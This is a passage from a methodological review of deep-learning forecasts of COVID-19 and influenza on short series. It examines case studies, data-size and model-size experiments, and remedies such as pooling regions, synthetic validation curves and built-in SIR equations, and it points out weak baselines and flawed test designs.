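Chandra and colleagues used the LSTM and bidirectional networks trained on the random split to forecast 60 days ahead, feeding each forecast back in as input. The networks predicted a general decline through October and November 2021, and the researchers judged another wave unlikely in those months but warned about new variants. The forecast was right, but the paper appeared on January 28, 2022, a week after the Omicron variant had pushed India above 300,000 new cases a day. That wave came after the forecast period, so it doesn't count as an error, and it could not have been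 predicted from the case counts up to September.

### A Malaysian hybrid and its reviewers

By 2025 data were no longer as scarce as in spring 2020, but the design of case studies had not changed much. Mahmud et al. (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, used 258 days of Malaysian data, from January 4 to September 18, 2021. They compared ARIMA, an LSTM, and a hybrid in which ARIMA makes the forecast and an LSTM then predicts ARIMA's errors. The hybrid is a reasonable idea because ARIMA handles the linear part and the network only has to learn what is left. They trained on the first 180 days, validated on the next 39 and tested on the last 39, looking more closely at the forecasts for September 12 to 18.

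The LSTM had 200 units, or about 162,000 parameters. It did worst on all three series.

| RMSE | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 1,602.76 | 1,831.03 | 1,581.63 |
| Recoveries | 1,993.60 | 2,877.57 | 1,993.31 |
| Deaths | 60.05 | 155.91 | 59.37 |

For recoveries and deaths, the LSTM's $R^2$ was negative (−0.89 and −2.40), so its forecasts were worse than a constant equal to the test-period average. The hybrid's advantage over ARIMA was 1.3% for new cases and 0.01% for recoveries. For deaths, the hybrid had a slightly lower RMSE than ARIMA but a higher mean absolute error. These results suggest that the network added almost nothing to ARIMA's accuracy. Yet the paper's discussion claims that the LSTM significantly outperformed ARIMA, the reverse of what its tables show, and recommends that health agencies consider adopting hybrid models.

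In PeerJ's published *Review History* (2025), one reviewer objected that seven forecast values were too few for statistical conclusions. The same reviewer pointed out that the manuscript used July 18 to August 14 as test data in one place and as validation data in another, and left out the following four weeks. A second reviewer asked why the authors had picked September 12 to 18. The editor questioned the single split and asked for significance tests and an explanation of the negative $R^2$ values.

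The revision closed the gap in the data and acknowledged that a single split may lead to overfitting to one partition of the data, but it kept the test week of September 12 to 18. It also added Diebold–Mariano tests, which check whether the difference between two methods' errors is larger than chance would produce. These found no significant difference for new cases or recoveries. For deaths, the hybrid beat ARIMA with a test statistic of 3.1088 and a p-value of 0.0209. These values match a t-test with six degrees of freedom, which corresponds to seven forecasts. The reviewer's objection therefore still applies to the hybrid's only significant advantage.

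It is also unclear which days the error tables cover. During the featured week, ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths every day, while the actual numbers were 592 on September 12, about 292 on the 13th and about 463 on the 15th. Even if ARIMA had been exactly right on the other four days, its mean absolute error for the week would have been about 96, but the table gives 43.6. The tables presumably cover a different period from the plots and the significance test. If so, the hybrid was better than ARIMA on deaths in one week and about equal to it over the longer test.

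### How typical these studies are

Kamalov and colleagues found 152 papers on forecasting COVID-19 with deep learning, published between April 2020 and February 2022, and kept 53 after a quality check. The LSTM and its variants were the most common choice, and most models used input windows of only five to seven days. They write that for inputs that short, a plain recurrent network or even a simple feed-forward network should do about as well, so the popularity of the LSTM is hard to justify. Some teams built models on as little as two weeks of data.

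Most studies seem to have tested their networks on a single hold-out period. Kamalov et al. describe five representative studies of GRUs and LSTMs in detail, and each used one test period at the end of the series: the last 14 days in one study, and the last 20%, 25%, 30% and 33% in the others. Five papers are a small sample, and the reviewers chose them to illustrate the models rather than the test methods. But Chimmula and Zhang, Zhao et al., Pal et al. and Mahmud et al. also used a single test period at the end of the series.

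Missing baselines were common too. Kamalov and colleagues briefly summarise 16 LSTM studies in a table. Going by these summaries, six studies compared the network with a statistical or growth model such as ARIMA or exponential regression, and the other ten compared it only with other machine-learning models or with nothing. No last-value baseline is listed for any study, though the summaries may omit some that the papers included. Data for five of the 16 studies ended by May 2020, so they covered one wave at most.

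Kamalov and colleagues also call cumulative totals an inappropriate target. By their estimate, repeating the previous day's total usually gives a MAPE below 0.5%. Many of the errors in their tables are no better than that, including 0.27% for two LSTM studies, one of 37 European countries and one of 171 countries, and 0.47% for a study of Mexico. The models may be good, but these errors alone don't show that they forecast better than repeating the previous day's total.

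Poorly defined measures then spread from the papers into the reviews. Kamalov and colleagues' MAPE column includes 99.91–99.99 for a study they describe as having a high $R^2$, and 0.998 for what their text identifies as a correlation. *Early survey with bibliometric analysis on machine learning approaches* pairs the RMSE of the Canadian LSTM's short-term forecast (34.83) with an accuracy of 92.6%, which is close to the accuracy of its long-term forecast. Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues credit the best ARIMA performance to a study with a MAPE of 999.1. Taken literally, this would mean that its forecasts missed by about ten times the true value on average.

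The reviews also report conflicting results about which network is best, sometimes within a single review, because the studies they cover conflict. In Kamalov and colleagues' survey, a convolutional network had the lowest error in a study of 266 countries, an LSTM did best in a study of 171 countries, a GRU did best in Egypt and Kuwait, and the autoencoder did best in Zeroual and colleagues' comparison. One study of Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom found the LSTM to be the worst of four. The early survey lists an Iranian study in which linear regression had an RMSE of 7.562 and an LSTM 27.187. If one architecture were clearly better on short epidemic series, it should do best more consistently than this. Small differences, single test periods and different amounts of tuning would together produce about this pattern.

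Kamalov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that deep learning has outperformed traditional approaches to forecasting COVID-19, while conceding that results are mixed and depend on the country and the period. The evidence they collected is too weak to show that deep learning has done better. Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues, who reviewed studies reporting $R^2$ values from 0.64 to 1, are more careful. They write that the results cannot be compared because the methods were not trained on the same data.

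## Experiments that vary the amount of data and the size of the model

A case study reports the error of one network on one series, which is not enough to tell whether scarce data caused the error. To find out, researchers have to vary the amount of data or the size of the network and measure how the error changes. Several teams have done this with epidemic data, but most of them also changed something else, usually the days used for testing.

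### Three models on 71 countries

Nakıp, Çopur and Güzeliş (2020), in *Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases*, tried to explain why machine-learning forecasts of COVID-19 failed after a few days. They forecast active cases in 71 countries with linear regression, a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, and an LSTM, and trained a separate model for each horizon from 1 to 30 days. Of the 78 inputs in each example, 42 came from the daily series of active cases, deaths and recoveries, which works out to 14 days of each, and 36 described the country, for example its median age and number of hospital beds. They also tried three methods of selecting a subset of the inputs.

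They scored each model by its average $r^2$ over ten random splits of the examples, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. This version of $r^2$ can be negative.

All three models had a test $r^2$ above 0.9 up to three days ahead. Beyond that the two networks got worse quickly, while linear regression held up to about two weeks ahead. No model had an $r^2$ above zero at horizons longer than 20 days. Linear regression was the best model at every horizon except 30 days.

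The LSTM's $r^2$ on its training data never fell below 0.73. On the test data it was negative after 15 days, and at 30 days it was −1.45 even with the best choice of inputs, which means its squared error was about two and a half times that of always forecasting the test average. The feed-forward network fit its training data even better, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.9, but its test scores also fell sharply.

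Nakıp and colleagues blame the small sample, and the ranking fits that explanation, since the simplest model won. But linear regression showed a wide gap too, with a training $r^2$ above 0.7 and a test $r^2$ below zero after 20 days. For $n$ independent examples, $p$ weights and normally distributed inputs, the test error of linear regression should exceed its training error by a factor of about

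$$\frac{1}{(1-p/n)^2}.$$

A fall from 0.7 to below zero means that the error grew by a factor of at least 3.3. For a model with 79 weights, growth that large requires 175 training examples or fewer, which is about two and a half per country.

The dataset almost certainly had far more rows than that. The inputs include average temperatures up to March 2020, so the series probably ran to at least the end of March. Seventy days would give about 2,100 training examples at a 20-day horizon, and the formula would then predict a test error only 8% above the training error. The likely explanation is that most rows carried little information. Many countries had no cases in January and February, so their windows were all zeros. The data also included only a few very large outbreaks, which dominate any squared error on raw counts.

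Nakıp and colleagues did not include a last-value baseline, which makes the 0.9 at three days hard to judge. If active cases grew by 5% a day everywhere and the standard deviation across countries was twice the mean, repeating the last value would give an $r^2$ of 0.98 at three days, 0.66 at 15 days and 0.26 at 30 days. Growth was much faster in March 2020, and the baseline would have done worse then. Still, the three-day result is weak evidence of skill, and a linear regression can copy the baseline by putting a weight of 1 on the latest count. If the baseline would have scored above zero at 20 days, the regression lost accuracy by fitting its other weights.

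### Which way the design biases the result

The random split leaks information, which makes every score too good and helps flexible models most. The LSTM did worse than linear regression despite this advantage. The leak probably also makes the three-day limit optimistic.

A random split also has the benefit of drawing test examples from the same months as the training examples, so a new variant or policy cannot explain the gap between training and test scores. That gap is almost entirely due to overfitting, which cannot be isolated with a single epidemic curve.

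Nakıp and colleagues stopped training when the training loss had not improved for 30 epochs, up to a maximum of 600. This rule saves time but does not prevent overfitting, so it put the two networks at a disadvantage and probably exaggerated their generalisation gaps. Stopping based on the loss on separate validation data might have narrowed linear regression's lead, or even reversed it at some horizons.

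The choice of settings favoured the networks, because they had more configurations to try and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's accuracy. Nakıp and colleagues picked the inputs for each model and horizon by their cross-validation scores, and seem to have picked the layer sizes in the same way. With four possible sizes per layer, the feed-forward network had 16 configurations and the LSTM had 64, while linear regression had no layer sizes to tune.

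Two of the three faults therefore helped the networks, which still performed worse, and only the stopping rule hurt them. The finding that an LSTM overfitted these data is fairly reliable, but the estimate of how much worse it performed is not.

This design confounds the horizon with sample size, because a longer horizon leaves fewer training windows. If the first dataset had 70 days, each country contributed 56 windows at a 1-day horizon and only 27 at 30 days. Nakıp and colleagues repeated the experiment on an extended dataset covering January 22 to July 20, 2020. Over those 181 days, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 30 days removes only 17% of the windows, but the scores still fell steeply, so the horizon matters apart from its effect on sample size.

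They report that all three models improved significantly at every horizon on the extended data, and they attribute this to the larger sample. However, the text gives July 20 as the end date of both datasets, so it is unclear how much data they added. The added days would also have covered a later phase of the pandemic, when active cases in many countries were changing more slowly and were easier to forecast.

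On the first dataset, linear regression did unusually well at exactly 15 days, which they attributed to the 14-day quarantine period. This result did not hold on the extended data, where the regression's $r^2$ at 15 days was only about 0.5. A real quarantine effect should also have helped at 14 and 16 days, so the 15-day result was probably due to chance in the first sample.

### Longer training periods, different test days

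Liu, Fung and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Matrix Profile-Guided Attention LSTM Model for Forecasting COVID-19 Cases*, reached the opposite conclusion, that performance was not associated with the size of the training set. They compared nine models on US hospital admissions, cases and deaths over 523 days, from March 1, 2020 to August 5, 2021. Their own model adds to an LSTM a matrix profile, which records how much each week of the series differs from the most similar other week, and an attention mechanism, which lets the network weight some days more than others.

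They held out the last 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the series in turn. The table gives the RMSE for daily cases for three of the simpler models. SARIMA is ARIMA with a seasonal component. The training lengths and start dates are calculated from these percentages.

| Training days | Test period starts | SARIMA | Plain RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 471 | mid-June 2021 | 48,894 | 36,302 | 40,778 |
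| 418 | late April 2021 | 43,200 | 48,930 | 8,524 |
| 366 | early March 2021 | 43,891 | 48,583 | 6,616 |
| 314 | early January 2021 | 285,458 | 44,628 | 54,149 |
| 262 | mid-November 2020 | 182,561 | 46,251 | 76,302 |

The table can neither support nor refute an effect of sample size, because each row changes both the amount of data and the phase of the epidemic. The LSTM did worst with the two smallest training sets, and the same is true for hospital admissions, which appears to contradict the claim of no association. But the shorter training sets also had harder test periods. Even SARIMA, which has few parameters, had more than six times the error in the fourth row as in the third, because training in the fourth row ended near the top of the winter wave. The longest training set also had a hard test period, since the Delta variant was driving US cases up again in July 2021.

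The LSTM's two small errors also look doubtful. In the third row, its RMSE (6,616) nearly equals its mean absolute error (6,525), which is possible only if it missed by about the same amount every day. US cases fell to roughly 12,000 a day in June 2021, so a constant miss of 6,500 would have been about a 50% error that month. The reported percentage error is 11%, which fits about 60,000 cases a day, the level in March. The LSTM's score probably covers only a few days at the start of the test period.

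Guo, Lin and Meng (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Forecast*, trained a 100-unit LSTM on global daily cases from the first 220, 240 or 260 days of 2021 and forecast the rest of the year. The relative error fell from 18.7% to 10.3% and then to 8.2% as the training data grew. However, the forecast period also shrank, from 145 days to 105, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

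In another of their runs, with the same 220 training days, the error rose from 18.7% to 25.4% when the forecast was extended by 35 days to 180. The additional days ran into early 2022, when Omicron was spreading, so the run can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of a new variant.

Sample size may still have mattered more in this study than it appears from the day counts. The network read 100 days and forecast 100 days, so 220 days of data gave only 21 training examples, and 260 days gave 61. But when Guo and colleagues shortened both windows to 60 days, the error rose from 10.3% to 37.1%, even though the 240-day series then gave 121 examples instead of 41. They chose the 100-day window based on its error on the test period.

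Much longer series are available for influenza. In *LSTM-based recurrent neural network provides effective short term flu forecasting*, Amendolara, Sant and colleagues (2023) used 816 weeks of data on flu-like illness in New England. They trained on 400, 540 or 700 of those weeks, with three runs for each size, each using different weeks. The average error one week ahead was 0.51 percentage points of outpatient visits with 400 weeks, 0.34 with 540 and 0.42 with 700. The three 400-week runs had errors of 0.66, 0.54 and 0.34, so the choice of weeks mattered as much as their number.

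Their validation results also support the suspicion that Nakıp and colleagues' scores are too good at long horizons. Three-fold cross-validation, which also trains on weeks after the test block, gave errors of 0.21 at one week and 0.38 at ten weeks. Training only on earlier weeks gave errors of 0.23 and 0.72, though part of the difference comes from the shorter training sets in the early rounds of that test.

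Tsan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Prediction of Influenza-like Illness and Respiratory Disease Using LSTM and ARIMA*, compared five and ten years of weekly data from Taiwan. With the longer series, the LSTM's RMSE for flu-like illness fell from 720 to 517, while ARIMA's rose from 2,565 to 8,174. However, the published LSTM procedure keeps only the first 100 observations and trains on 80 of them. If they ran it as published, the LSTM had 80 weeks of training data both times and only the dates changed, so its lower error would not show that networks benefit from more data.

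### Bigger and smaller networks

If the only problem were having too many parameters for too few days of data, smaller networks should forecast better. Rahbar and Yazdani (2021), in *Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases, Using an Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search Approach*, used an algorithm to search for the best number of layers, units per layer, activation functions and look-back window for a network that forecasts Iran's daily cases. The algorithm started from random candidates and repeatedly altered them towards the best one so far. They compared four networks from this search with five that they designed by hand, and trained each for 2,000 epochs.

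The table gives the average loss on the held-out 20% of the data for five of the nine networks. The parameter counts assume four inputs a day.

| Network | Look-back window (days) | Parameters | Loss (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best searched network | 24 | 7,233 | 1.23 |
| Worst searched network | 21 | 7,273 | 1.85 |
| Hand-set network 1 | 32 | 19,393 | 3.39 |
| Hand-set network 2 | 28 | 7,041 | 4.50 |
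| Hand-set network 3 | 20 | 7,041 | 6.69 |

Size does not explain these losses. The third hand-set network was slightly smaller than the best searched one, but its loss was more than five times as high, and the largest network did better than two much smaller ones. Validation loss began to rise after about 700 epochs for the third hand-set network and after about 1,000 for the second.

The searched networks had an unfair advantage because the search scored its candidates on the same held-out data used for the results in the table. It tested 10 or 20 candidates in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations. The run with 20 candidates per round found the network with the lowest loss, as one would expect from selection alone.

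Rahbar and Yazdani also trained the best network on case counts alone, without other inputs such as a marker for public holidays. Its final losses, in units of 10⁻³, were 3.05 in training and 3.39 in validation, compared with 1.34 and 1.64 with all the inputs. They say that the network trained on case counts alone overfitted after about 400 epochs, but the gap between training and validation loss is about 0.3 in both cases. That network mainly fitted its training data worse, which is a sign of missing information more than of overfitting. The validation loss of the network with all the inputs is 1.23 in one table and 1.64 in another, both averages of three runs. Chance variation in training can therefore account for much of the difference between the networks compared in the search.

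In Liu and colleagues' tuning runs, the plain LSTM's average loss also differed little between network sizes. It was 279 across six runs with 32 units and 288 across four runs with 128 units, although the larger network has about 15 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the dropout rate varied between runs, from 0.02 to 0.95. Within the 32-unit runs alone, the loss ranged from 188 to 405.

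Even a very large network can outperform other methods on little data. Amendolara and colleagues trained an LSTM with three bidirectional layers of 500 units, roughly 14 million parameters in the usual implementation, on a few hundred weeks. Its error one week ahead was less than half that of the next best method they tried. They tuned the LSTM by hand and the other methods with software, which they concede may have widened the gap. Their data also covered several flu seasons and so contained several peaks, unlike a case curve from spring 2020.

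Larger models need more data to benefit from their size. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, a 2025 paper on models trained with simulated epidemics, fits the test error to $24.80 \times N^{-0.085}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters lower the error by about 18%. As the simulated data grew, models with 0.6 to 1.3 million parameters improved quickly and then levelled off, while those with about 7 million kept improving. A forecaster with only one real case curve cannot generate more real data in the same way.

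### Learning curves with the period held constant

Researchers outside epidemiology have been more successful at separating the effect of sample size from the difficulty of the test period. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) started the debate in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* by comparing the two kinds of method on 1,045 monthly series, each with only 66 to 144 observations. Most of the machine-learning methods, which included an LSTM, did worse than repeating the value from the same season.

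Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, suspected that this result depended on the series being short. They took 90 series from various fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They trained five statistical and five machine-learning methods on the first 18 values and forecast the next one, then repeated the test, adding one observation to the training data each time, until they reached the end of the series. At each length they ranked the ten methods and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

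This design handles changing conditions well. All ten methods try to forecast the same value, so a hard test point affects them all, and one unusual stretch in one series has little effect on an average over 90 series.

The statistical methods performed better with up to about 144 observations, and the machine-learning methods overtook them as the series grew longer. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, the machine-learning methods only caught up, and ARIMA had the best average rank overall. The machine-learning methods used the recursive strategy and might have done better with a different one. Another suggested explanation is that longer horizons may need more data.

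For epidemic forecasters, 144 observations is a useful warning but not a threshold. In mid-2020, a country's daily series was about that long or shorter. But Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested no neural networks, and their results are not specific to outbreaks. An LSTM with thousands of weights may need a longer series than their decision trees and penalised regressions did.

Simulated data avoid the problem of changing conditions. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) generated series from fixed formulas. In one experiment, each value depended on the previous three plus noise. They fitted a separate linear model to each series, using either the last three values or the last ten. The ten-value model's error was 86% above that of the best method with 18 observations per series, and 2.7% above it with 180. Only the amount of data changed, so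 the difference shows how it affects a model with too many parameters.

With 18 observations, a model with two past values forecast better than one with three, although three was the correct number. When data are very scarce, a slightly wrong model with fewer parameters can forecast better than the true one.

Every kind of model in these simulations, including the recurrent networks, generally improved as the series became longer. But more data did not always make the recurrent network competitive. On a single series of 6,000 values that switched between two patterns of behaviour, its error was the highest of any method, 14% above the lowest.

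Comparable curves for real epidemics are rare. For dengue in Panama City, *Assessing the Effect of Climate Variables on the Incidence of Dengue Cases* (2021) reports that SARIMA needed at least six years of weekly data to come close to its accuracy with 16 years. If a seasonal model with few parameters needs six years, a few months are unlikely to be enough for a network that must learn the same yearly cycle. *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) compared an LSTM with a network that includes a disease-transmission model, using training periods of 40 to 58 weeks. It gives only averages over these lengths, so readers cannot tell whether the LSTM was catching up as the training period grew.

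The simulations and the 90-series study show that a short series alone can make a flexible model perform worse than a simple one. Nakıp and colleagues' experiment is the best sign that this happened to LSTMs on COVID-19 data, because it compared three models over the same horizons and months. None of these epidemic studies kept the test weeks fixed and lengthened only the training period, so it is still unknown how much of an LSTM's error on later waves came from the short series.

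## Experiments with remedies for scarce data

Some remedies restrain the network so that it fits less noise. Others add information about later peaks, drawn from other regions, other diseases or a simulator. To show that a remedy reduces overfitting, researchers would have to train the same network with and without it, using the same forecast origins, and compare both training and test errors. Most published trials report only test errors, so they can show that forecasts improved but seldom show why.

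### Networks with less freedom

The extreme learning machine that Javid and colleagues used is about as restrained as a neural network can be. Write $z$ for the features that its fixed random layer computes from the latest counts. The forecast is $Oz$, and the best output weights $O$ under the L2 penalty have an exact formula:

$$O = T Z^{\top}\left(Z Z^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $Z$ are the feature vectors of the training examples, and $T$ holds the matching targets. There are no epochs to count and no early stopping to tune. The penalty also lowers the number of parameters that the model effectively uses, which is

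$$\mathrm{df} = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+\lambda},$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $Z$, a measure of how strongly the data vary in each direction. If four directions have $s_i^2$ of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and $\lambda=1$, the four output weights count as about 2.5. The sum can never exceed the number of training examples, however many hidden units the network has.

Javid and colleagues averaged their errors over 100 random draws of the fixed weights, so that a lucky draw would not inflate the result. They found the network more accurate than a cubic polynomial, the only alternative they tested, but mainly when they chose the settings anew each day. Using data for Sweden up to May 12, 2020, they forecast cumulative totals of 27,737 for May 13, 28,522 for May 15 and 30,841 for May 19. The reported totals were 27,909, 29,207 and 30,799, so the errors were 0.6%, 2.3% and 0.1%. A straight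 line through the totals for May 5 and May 11 gives errors of 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.5%, so it is more accurate on two of the three dates, even though its data end a day earlier. Three dates in one country are too few to settle the comparison, but they don't suggest that the network improved much on a straight line.

Another restraint is to make the network forecast a correction to a simple rule. Fong and Yeung (2023), in *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation*, combined two such corrections:

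$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)(y_T + R^1) + \alpha\,(p + R^2).$$

Here $y_T$ is the last observed value, $p$ extends the previous week's trend in a straight line, and the network outputs only $R^1$ and $R^2$. If it outputs zeros, the forecast is a mixture of two baselines, so a poorly trained network does limited damage. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mean absolute error for weekly cases in German states was 7,909, against 8,530 with the last value alone and 9,001 with the trend alone. For cumulative deaths in US states, the errors were 142.6, 169.7 and 139.3, in the same order. Neither the last value nor the trend was better in both countries, so using both was safer. Fong and Yeung left out the comparison that matters most for overfitting, which is with a network that forecasts raw counts. They say only that such a network was much less accurate in preliminary experiments.

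They also found that networks trained from different random starting weights varied widely, which they attributed to overfitting on limited data. In response, they trained 15 networks and averaged the ten that did best in validation. That average had the best typical rank in both countries, but a plain average of the five networks with $\alpha=0.5$ had lower errors for US deaths (142.6 against 147.3) and German cases (7,909 against 8,556). When validation data are as scarce as training data, networks can score best in validation mostly by chance.

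### Pooling regions

Wang, Adiga and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting*, tried to enlarge the training set by training one network on a group of similar US counties. They had 25 weeks of data, up to August 22, 2020, for 2,952 counties, the 50 states and eight countries. Each week from late May, they retrained every model and forecast weekly new cases one to four weeks ahead, with a last-value baseline for comparison. This is a much better evaluation than most of the case studies used.

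Wang and colleagues had 11 weeks of data for their first forecasts. With a look-back window of three weeks, this gave eight training examples per county for a plain recurrent network with about 3,700 weights. They already used dropout and early stopping. They then grouped the counties, either by state or with one of three algorithms that put counties with similar curves together. A group held 59 counties on average, which gave the same network about 470 examples and reduced the number of weights per example from more than 460 to about 8.

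The table gives the root mean squared error for counties, in cases per week.

| Method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 37 | 48 | 60 | 71 |
| Plain RNN, one per county | 65 | 79 | 95 | 109 |
| Plain RNN, one per group | 72 | 91 | 103 | 117 |
| Networks with several inputs | 50 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| SEIR model | 65 | 75 | 82 | 96 |
| Stacked ensemble | 46 | 49 | 59 | 62 |

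Pooling made the plain network worse on average, and every individual network did worse than the last-value baseline. Some groupings did beat the separate networks at some horizons. Grouping by state gave the lowest errors one and two weeks ahead, and grouping by one of the algorithms gave the lowest errors three and four weeks ahead. But a forecaster in June 2020 could not have known which grouping to use for which horizon.

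The theory predicts a better result than this. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, show that a pooled model is no more restrictive than a separate model for each series, even if the series have little in common. Each separate model is fitted to the past of its own series, so its forecast depends only on that past. One function that reads the whole past can therefore reproduce the forecasts of all the separate models. This is not true of regression in general, where two problems can share an input but need different answers.

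They also derive generalisation bounds for the two approaches. A standard bound for a finite set of models $\mathcal{H}$ shows the idea. With $n$ independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. If one model serves $K$ series, $n$ becomes $Kn$, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ can be $K$ times as large before the complexity term grows. Roughly speaking, a model for 59 counties can afford 59 times as many weights as a model for one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman report that even deliberately naive pooled models, such as high-order polynomials, were more accurate than established methods on benchmark datasets.

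Counties violate the assumption of independence. If $K$ series have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent series. With $\rho=0.5$, 59 counties are equivalent to about two independent series. Counties in one state had the same lockdown and the same shortage of tests, and the algorithms chose counties because their curves looked alike. Pooling similar series makes the average easier to estimate but adds few new kinds of outbreak. A group that included countries further along in the epidemic would add more, but it would also mix different testing systems and policies.

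Networks given death counts and growth rates as well as case counts had errors 11% to 12% lower than networks given case counts alone. But the extra inputs may not explain all of the improvement, because the two sets of networks also forecast longer horizons differently. Those with several inputs used a separately trained model for each week ahead, while those with one input fed their forecasts back in.

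The stacked ensemble is the only method in the table that beats the last-value baseline anywhere, by one case at three weeks and nine at four. For states it also beat the baseline at two weeks, with an error of 1,548 against 1,936. It feeds the forecasts of all the networks into another small network, which for counties has about 480 weights and at most two dozen weeks of one county's data to learn from. Such a network should overfit badly. Wang and colleagues trained it by leave-one-out cross-validation, using the same region's "other time points". If these included later weeks, the ensemble learned from data that a real forecast would not have. For the eight countries, its error was lower at four weeks (19,559) than at two (23,203), which is odd for a real forecast, although with so few countries it could be chance.

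Wang and colleagues conclude that their networks generalised well for counties and states, unlike the SEIR and last-value methods. That conclusion relies on the counties where a network turned out to be the best method, which they could identify only after seeing the results. The individual networks had a lower average error than the SEIR model for states, but a higher one than the last-value baseline for both states and counties.

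### Synthetic continuations of the current wave

Image classifiers train on rotated and cropped copies of each photograph, a trick called data augmentation. Case curves are harder to augment, because a stretched or shifted curve may describe an epidemic that could not happen. Fong and Yeung generated their extra curves from a disease model instead, an SIR model with deaths and reinfection. With $S$, $I$, $R$ and $D$ as shares of the population,

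$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{t+1} &= (1-\beta I_t)\,S_t, & I_{t+1} &= (1+\beta S_t+\omega R_t-\gamma-\delta)\,I_t,\\
R_{t+1} &= (1-\omega I_t)\,R_t+\gamma I_t, & D_{t+1} &= D_t+\delta I_t.
\end{aligned}
$$

For each of the 16 German states, they fitted the four rates to the latest 15 days, then to the latest 16, and so on up to 28. The 14 sets of estimates gave an average and a spread, from which they drew new rates at random. Running the equations with these rates, shifted 14 days into the future, produced plausible continuations of the current wave.

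They then used the synthetic curves mainly for validation. This let the network train on the most recent 49 days of real data, which the usual set-up reserves for validation. The table compares the two set-ups from June 1, 2021 to January 1, 2022, for their model, which joins a GRU to a transformer, and for two others.

| Network | Absolute error, real validation data | Absolute error, synthetic | WIS, real | WIS, synthetic |
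|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU with transformer | 3,726 | 3,350 | 2,836 | 2,902 |
| Graph recurrent network | 3,447 | 3,299 | 2,771 | 2,633 |
| LSTM | 3,412 | 3,337 | 2,670 | 3,139 |

Absolute errors fell by 10.1%, 4.3% and 2.2%. The weighted interval score, which also accounts for the uncertainty ranges, improved only for the graph network. It got 2.3% worse for the main model and 17.6% worse for the LSTM, which had been the best of the three models. When every forecast date is weighted equally, so that weeks with many cases don't dominate, the LSTM's absolute error also rose, by 2.6%.

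Fong and Yeung offer a good explanation for the worse scores, which is that their synthetic curves are smooth while real counts are noisy. The networks gave narrower ranges when cases were rising or falling fast, which is when a forecaster should be least sure. A network can pass validation on smooth curves without allowing for late reports or sudden jumps. Fong and Yeung suggest adding noise to the simulated data but did not test this.

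The gain also shrank over a longer period. In a comparison running to February 2022, which includes the first Omicron wave, synthetic validation data lowered the main model's absolute error by 2.7% but raised its weighted interval score by 13.7%. Fong and Yeung concede that the method did not clearly improve the latest forecasts. They had drawn the transmission rate from estimates for the preceding weeks, so the synthetic curves could continue the Delta wave at slightly different speeds but could not include a faster-spreading variant.

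The synthetic waves may not be what improved the point forecasts. Using them for validation also freed seven more weeks of recent real data for training. When Fong and Yeung instead added the synthetic curves to the training data and kept the recent real data for validation, the error fell by only 0.8%. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from training on more recent data. They could have tested this by training on all the real data for a fixed number of epochs, without validation data. They did estimate the distance between datasets and found that the synthetic examples resembled the test weeks more than the historical data did. This makes the approach plausible but doesn't show that it reduced the generalisation gap.

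### Epidemic equations inside the network

If the equations of an epidemic are roughly known, a network doesn't have to learn them from 80 days of data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Recurrent Neural Network and Differential Equation Based Spatiotemporal Infectious Disease Model*, built an SIR equation into a forecaster for Italian regions. The equation takes the share of people currently infected, $I(t)$, to the next day:

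$$I(t+1) = (1-\gamma)I(t) + \big(\beta_1 I(t) + \beta_2 I_e(t)\big)\,S(t).$$

$S(t)$ is the share still susceptible, calculated from past values of $I$. The term $I_e$ stands for infections that arrive from neighbouring regions. These are not observed, so three stacked LSTM cells estimate them from the neighbours' last three days of data. Training fits all of the model's roughly 16,400 parameters together, including the equation's three.

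Li and colleagues trained their model on 81 days of data and tested it on the next 32, up to June 18, 2020. They also tried training on only 46 days. They report errors for three of the 20 regions. For one-day forecasts in Lombardy, which has about 10 million people, the model's error corresponds to roughly 1,000 people, compared with 1,600 for a feed-forward network, 9,800 for ARIMA and 11,800 for the SIR equation without neighbours.

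These competing models look too weak. A model that repeated the previous day's number would miss by 9,800 only if the number of infected people in Lombardy changed by that much every day. That could not have lasted long, since all of Italy had fewer than 70,000 active cases in mid-May. Over the test period the national figure fell by about 1,400 a day, so Lombardy's probably changed by less than 1,000 on most days, and repeating the previous day's number might well have been more accurate than the hybrid. Li and colleagues tested neither that method nor a plain LSTM, the network that the equation was meant to improve on. They say that applying earlier LSTM designs for spatial data directly to COVID-19 gave poor results, but they report no figures.

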